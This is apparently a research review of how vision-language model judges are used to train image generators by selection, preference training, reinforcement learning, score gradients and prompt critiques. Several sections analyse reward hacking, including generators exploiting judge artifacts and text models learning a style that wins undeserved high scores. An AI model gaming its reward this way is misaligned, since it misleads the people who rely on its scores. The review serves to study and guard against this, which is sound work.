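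Of the missing tests, the easiest to run would be whether the judge's reasons agree with human reasons. VideoScore2's annotators wrote comments on three aspects of every video, and He and colleagues held out 500 videos for testing. A researcher could compare the judge's traces for those videos with the comments, as Wang and colleagues did for judges of text. Comments on brief flaws would be especially useful, because the researcher could check whether the flaws appeared in any of the frames the judge received.

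## Using the judge to improve a generator

Developers can use a judge to improve a generator in five ways. The judge can pick the best of several images, label pairs of images for preference training, score images for reinforcement learning, supply the gradient of its score, or write a critique that is used to improve the prompt. In the first four, the generator normally receives only a choice, a label or a number, so a false claim in the judge's reasoning trace does harm only if it changes the verdict. In the fifth, a false claim can reach the generator through the new prompt.

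### Choosing images and labelling pairs

The simplest method is best-of-n selection, which leaves the generator unchanged. The generator makes $n$ images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for a prompt $c$, and the user receives the one with the highest score $r$:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x_i}\; r(x_i, c)$$

Suppose a generator draws three red cups correctly 30 percent of the time. A judge that always recognizes a correct image can raise the success rate to 76 percent by choosing among four images, because at least one of the four is correct that often. More images also give the judge more chances to go wrong. If one image in 100 has an odd artifact that the judge rates above every good image, such an image appears in 4 percent of groups of four but 39 percent of groups of fifty.

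A judge can also select images before they are finished. In RewardDance, Wu and colleagues start several denoising runs from different random noise and use the judge to drop the less promising ones along the way. To save computation, they use a version of the judge that scores one image at a time.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) changes the generator itself. The judge compares two images for the same prompt and labels one the winner, $y_w$, and the other the loser, $y_l$. The loss for that pair is

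$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry formula, and $\lambda$ controls how far the model may move from the copy. The two models are identical at the start, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the model becomes 1.5 times as likely as the copy to produce the winner and half as likely to produce the loser, the loss falls to 0.29 with $\lambda = 1$. Diffusion models don't provide these probabilities directly, so diffusion versions of DPO use an approximation based on denoising errors.

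The loss uses the judge's label but not its reasoning trace. If the judge mislabels one pair in five at random, most labels are still correct and training mostly improves the generator. But if it makes the same mistake every time, such as always preferring the glossier image, the generator learns to make glossy images.

*Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses DPO with a judge that explains its scores, but it trains a model that rewrites prompts and leaves the image generator fixed. The model writes several versions of a user's prompt, the generator makes an image from each, and the same model scores the images. The prompts behind the highest- and lowest-scoring images become the preferred and rejected examples. The model also grades its own written evaluations and trains on pairs of those, so the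 explanations affect how it learns to judge. But a model that misreads an image may well approve its own misreading. Because the generator isn't trained, the method also can't show how an image generator would respond to labels from a judge that reasons.

### Reinforcement learning on scores

Reinforcement learning uses the size of the score as well as the order of the images. The usual objective is

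$$\max_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,c)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the generator's images, and the second penalizes the generator for drifting from its original behaviour. The penalty depends only on how far the generator has drifted, so it limits genuine improvement as well as reward hacking.

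RationalRewards scores each image from 1 to 4 on several dimensions, and Wang and colleagues average the ones that apply. For "three red cups on a table", text rendering doesn't apply because the prompt includes no text to render. A correct image might get 4.0 for prompt adherence and 3.6 for visual quality, an average of 3.8. An image with four cups might get 2.0 and 3.8, an average of 2.9. If the judge mistakes one of the red cups in the correct image for a blue one and gives 2.5 for adherence, that image's average drops to 3.05.

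The training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, generates a group of images for each prompt and converts their scores to rewards between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average image. It then moves the generator towards images rewarded above 0.5 and away from those below. If the group's average score is 3.3, the image with the imaginary blue cup, which scored 3.05, gets a reward below 0.5, and training makes a correct image less likely. The generator never receives the judge's sentence about the blue cup, so a score of 3.05 with no stated reason would have the same effect.

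Some developers therefore leave out the judge's written analysis. *Uniworld-V2* (2025) describes an image editor trained on scores from a VLM that rates each edit from 0 to 5 and has had no additional training for the task. The reward is the expected score, as in Z-Reward. The developers also tested versions in which the VLM writes a brief analysis before scoring, and chose to train without one.

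### RationalRewards' results

Wang and colleagues trained three text-to-image generators with RationalRewards, MultiReward (a scalar reward) and an untrained judge. The untrained judge is Qwen3-VL-32B, which was RationalRewards' teacher. The table shows overall scores on UniGenBench++, which tests ten skills including layout, logic and text rendering.

| Generator | Before training | MultiReward | Untrained 32B judge | RationalRewards (8B) |
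|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 60.97 | 60.12 | 66.53 | 70.34 |
| SD-3.5-Medium | 60.71 | 62.55 | 66.71 | 70.56 |
| Qwen-Image | 78.36 | 75.61 | 80.17 | 82.60 |

These figures come from the paper's table. The paper's text gives 62.55 and 66.71 as the FLUX.1-dev scores for the two rival rewards, but in the table those are the SD-3.5-Medium scores.

The overall scores also don't consistently match the skill scores. Before training, each generator's overall score equals the average of its ten skill scores, apart from rounding, but after training most of the overall scores are higher than that average. With RationalRewards, the skill scores average 67.94 for FLUX.1-dev, 65.78 for SD-3.5-Medium and 81.11 for Qwen-Image. By these averages, RationalRewards still comes first for all three generators, but its lead over the untrained judge shrinks from 2.4–3.9 points to 1.5–3.3, and the improvement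 in SD-3.5-Medium shrinks from 9.9 points to 5.1.

The comparison with the untrained judge mainly shows the benefit of training a judge with PARROT, which also gave RationalRewards information from human choices. It provides little evidence about the value of written reasons, because Wang and colleagues present both models as reasoning judges. They attribute the advantage of RationalRewards to its more stable scores, since an untrained VLM can give very different scores to two images of similar quality. They chose training prompts for which RationalRewards gave the generator's first images an average score below 3.0. If they used the same prompts with the other rewards, this choice may have favoured their own judge.

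Much of the improvement doesn't require a specially trained judge. On FLUX.1-dev, the untrained judge accounts for 5.6 of the 9.4 points gained. *Trust Your Critic* (2026) reports separate experiments on SD-3.5-Medium, where reinforcement learning with untrained Qwen3-VL judges raised the UniGenBench++ score to 67.17 with the 8-billion-parameter judge and 67.79 with the 32-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues trained RationalRewards from the smaller judge. The training setups differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the larger judge didn't help much. On GenEval, the generator trained with the smaller judge scored higher, at 0.76 against 0.70. *Trust Your Critic* also reports better results with its own trained judge.

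RationalRewards lowered SD-3.5-Medium's text rendering score from 15.23 to 10.05, even though text rendering is one of the dimensions it judges. This may be because the generator rarely produces legible words. If every image in a group gets the same low score for its text, only the other dimensions distinguish the images, and training can improve those at the expense of the text. This can't be the whole explanation, since MultiReward raised the same generator's score to 21.84. On the other two generators, RationalRewards improved text rendering, from 32.18 to 52.57 on FLUX.1-dev and from 72.13 to 79.76 on Qwen-Image.

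### Following the gradient of the score

Z-Reward's student writes no reasons and gives an expected score on each of the four dimensions. Jin and colleagues combine these scores into one reward and train a generator on its gradient. RewardDance also trains generators on the gradient of a score, which is the probability of the word "yes".

A gradient provides more information about each image than a single score does, because it shows which changes would raise the score. These can include changes that people would dislike or not notice. Over 10,000 training steps, Z-Reward's own scores rose on all four dimensions, with realism and aesthetics rising fastest early on. Reward hacking could also have raised the scores, so Jin and colleagues had professional annotators compare images from before and after training.

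The annotators worked blind on 400 prompts that had not been used in training. For each prompt, they marked the new image as better than the old one, comparable or worse. With $G$, $S$ and $B$ as the counts of these three answers, the net preference was

$$\frac{G-B}{G+S+B} = 41.3\%$$

The 41.3 percent is the share of comparisons in which people judged the new image better minus the share in which they judged it worse, so it isn't the new image's win rate. It could come from 60 percent better, 21.3 percent comparable and 18.7 percent worse, or from about 71 percent better and 29 percent worse with no ties. Jin and colleagues don't report the separate counts. If each prompt contributed one judgment, the margin of error is at most about 9 points, so people clearly preferred the trained generator.

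This is better evidence of improvement than a benchmark scored by another model. But the generator was compared only with its version from before this training, so the result doesn't show that Z-Reward works better than another reward or that its teacher's reasoning helped.

### Rewriting the prompt from a critique

RationalRewards can also improve an image without changing the generator. The judge scores the first image on each dimension, justifies each score, summarizes the problems and writes a revised prompt. If any score is below 3.0, the generator makes a new image from the revised prompt; otherwise, the first image is kept. Wang and colleagues' procedure allows only one revision and does not check whether the second image is better.

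The judge takes about 0.4 seconds per image. In their main text, Wang and colleagues report about 384 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning per generator, but their table of settings lists about 16. If the judge runs on one GPU, it could produce about 3.5 million critiques in 384 hours, or 144,000 in 16. These estimates leave out the compute needed to make second images, so the loop would lose its compute advantage over reinforcement learning after somewhat fewer critiques.

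The table compares the loop with other methods on two image editors. ImgEdit-Bench covers general edits, with scores up to 5. PICA-Bench tests whether edits render physical effects such as lighting and reflections correctly. "Blind rewriting" is PromptEnhance, which rewrites the request before the editor has produced an image. A dash means Wang and colleagues give no score.

| Method | ImgEdit-Bench, FLUX.1 Kontext | ImgEdit-Bench, Qwen-Image-Edit | PICA-Bench, FLUX.1 Kontext | PICA-Bench, Qwen-Image-Edit |
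|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original editor | 3.52 | 4.27 | 41.07 | 49.71 |
| Blind rewriting | – | – | 45.28 | 50.97 |
| Reinforcement learning, EditReward | 3.66 | 4.25 | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning, untrained 32B judge | 3.67 | 4.25 | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning, RationalRewards | 3.84 | 4.38 | 44.25 | 54.11 |
| Critique loop | 4.01 | 4.43 | 48.12 | 55.65 |

The loop has the best score in every column, but on FLUX.1 Kontext, reinforcement learning did better at adding objects and at edits that combine several changes. The loop did much better at removing objects (3.84 against 2.92) and extracting them (3.37 against 2.68). On a third benchmark, GEdit-Bench, the loop scored 7.23 with FLUX.1 Kontext and reinforcement learning scored 7.37.

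It is also unclear which version of each editor the loop used. Wang and colleagues describe the loop as an alternative to reinforcement learning that needs no training and can match its results. But in their discussion of ImgEdit-Bench, they write that the loop raised the "RL-tuned" FLUX model from 3.84 to 4.01 and was applied on top of reinforcement learning for Qwen-Image-Edit. If so, the loop added 0.17 points for FLUX and 0.05 for Qwen-Image-Edit, and the results don't show that it can replace reinforcement learning.

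The comparison with blind rewriting is the most direct evidence on whether the critique is useful. On PICA-Bench, blind rewriting achieved about 60 percent of the loop's improvement on FLUX.1 Kontext, but only about 20 percent on Qwen-Image-Edit. The rest could come from seeing the first image and correcting its faults. It could also come from RationalRewards writing better prompts than PromptEnhance, or from prior reinforcement learning if the loop ran on the trained editors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a revised prompt might help simply by giving the generator more context.

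A cleaner control would have RationalRewards rewrite each prompt after seeing a different image made from the same prompt. The rewriter and the amount of detail would stay the same, but the critique would describe the wrong image. If the results were just as good, spotting the original image's faults would have contributed little.

The harm from a false critique in this loop depends on the wording of the revised prompt. If the judge reports a blue cup in an image of three red ones, a prompt for "three red cups, all the same red" would do little harm, but an instruction to "replace the blue cup with a red one" could make an image editor add a fourth cup. Even then, the false critique affects only one image, whereas a false score in reinforcement learning changes the generator for every later user.

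### Do written reasons prevent reward hacking?

Wang and colleagues argue that a judge is harder to exploit if it has to justify its scores. A scalar reward model can give a high score because of an irrelevant feature, whereas a reasoning judge would have to find something in the image to support the score. Their main evidence is that when Qwen-Image was trained with a scalar reward, the reward kept rising while the images visibly deteriorated, but with RationalRewards the images stayed good.

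The benchmark scores provide some support. Training with MultiReward lowered the style scores of all three generators in the UniGenBench++ comparison by 9 to 12 points, while training with RationalRewards left them almost unchanged or raised them slightly. MultiReward therefore seems to have damaged something it didn't measure well.

But these results don't show that the written reasons made the difference. RationalRewards and the scalar rewards also differ in their training data and starting models. RationalRewards judges several dimensions separately, which could make it harder to exploit even without written justifications. The form of the reward can matter a good deal whether or not the judge explains its scores. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that a checklist of requirements specific to each prompt is the better reward for prompt adherence, while a Bradley-Terry model trained on human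 comparisons is better for aesthetics. Combining the two rewards improved both prompt adherence and aesthetics.

The proposed mechanism is also doubtful, because the printed template for single images puts each score before its justification. Even if the justification came first, the judge could support an inflated score by describing a detail that isn't in the image, and nothing in this use of RationalRewards checks for that.

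RewardDance also claims resistance to reward hacking, although its judge writes no reasons while it trains a generator. Wu and colleagues compared two judges with 2 billion parameters, one that produced a score through an added output layer and one that used the probability of "yes". Rewards varied more under the second judge, which they interpret as a sign that the generator was still producing diverse images instead of repeating a few that scored well. They report that larger judges, up to 26 billion parameters, were more resistant still. The judge's training data did include explanations, which may have contributed to this resistance.

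However, high variance is weak evidence of resistance. Wang and colleagues treat the high variance of EditReward's scores as a source of instability, and the gradual fall in the variance of RationalRewards' scores as a sign of healthy training. But variance can be high because the images differ or because the judge is inconsistent, and it can fall because the images have all become good or all become alike. Distinguishing between these explanations requires looking at the images.

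Other researchers have reduced reward hacking without using written reasons. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that generators exploit rewards for both aesthetics and prompt adherence, typically by producing images with unrealistic artifacts that still score highly. Adding a separate reward for images without artifacts reduced the problem. The method in *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) keeps updating the reward model as the generator changes, using reference images as examples of good output. In human comparisons with earlier methods, its images won 70.0 percent of the time on quality and 72.4 percent on aesthetics.

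### A controlled test with text judges

The most careful comparison of judges with and without reasoning was done on text. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the large model gpt-oss-120b as a stand-in for human judgment. They had it score responses from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict those scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first learned to reproduce the large model's reasoning. They then used each judge to train language models and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

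After training, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a similar degree on ordinary responses. But when the non-reasoning judges were used as rewards, the language models trained with them got higher and higher scores from their judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall, a typical sign of reward hacking. Models trained with reasoning judges got high scores from both their judge and gpt-oss-120b. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters worked better as a reward than a non-reasoning one with 14 billion, and judges that reasoned longer produced better results.

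The responses themselves weaken this apparent support for written reasons. The models trained with reasoning judges had learned a style that earned undeserved high scores from gpt-oss-120b as well as from their own judge. The style also worked on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, where an 8-billion-parameter model won about 90 percent of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Reasoning had prevented the hacking that gpt-oss-120b could detect, but training still exploited a weakness that the judges shared.

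The reasoning judges also had gpt-oss-120b's reasoning to learn from. Liu and colleagues found that this was essential, and that judges trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone did worse. A judge that learns from this reasoning may copy gpt-oss-120b's mistakes along with its standards, which would help explain why both overrated the same responses.

These results can't be applied directly to images, but they cast doubt on how image studies measure success. VLMs score the images on UniGenBench++ and ImgEdit-Bench. If such a VLM shares a weakness with RationalRewards, reinforcement learning could raise both the reward and the benchmark score without people finding the images any better. Wang and colleagues show that the reward and the benchmark score rose together, which rules out only hacking that the benchmark's VLM can detect. Their main results include sample images but no blind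 human comparison like the one for Z-Reward.

### Separating true reasons from accurate scores

No published study appears to have trained image generators with judges that differ only in how faithful their traces are. The closest is a study of text judges by Wang and colleagues. The judge rewarded for matching human reasons produced the better language model, but it also gave more accurate verdicts.

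A generator trained only on a judge's scores can't respond to the judge's reasoning, so the effects of better reasons and better verdicts are hard to separate. Two judges that agreed on every image's score would train the same generator, even if one wrote only true statements and the other wrote nonsense. Better reasoning traces can help only by changing scores, and they might do so mainly on the unusual images that a generator starts to produce late in training, which ordinary preference benchmarks don't contain.

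In a suitable experiment, researchers would train three judges from the same VLM on the same images, human choices and scores. The first would learn from traces whose claims people had checked, the second from traces with added false claims that still fit the scores, and the third without traces. The first two would have to write their traces before scoring, and the researchers would have to confirm that editing a trace changes the score. If all three judges were equally accurate on ordinary images, the researchers would then use each one to train a separate copy of the same generator.

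At regular intervals, people would compare each generator's images with those from before training. If checked traces prevent reward hacking, human ratings should keep rising with the reward for longer in the first generator than in the other two. The comparisons would need to be fairly large, because with 400 prompts the margin of error on a net preference can reach 10 points, and halving it would take 1,600 prompts.
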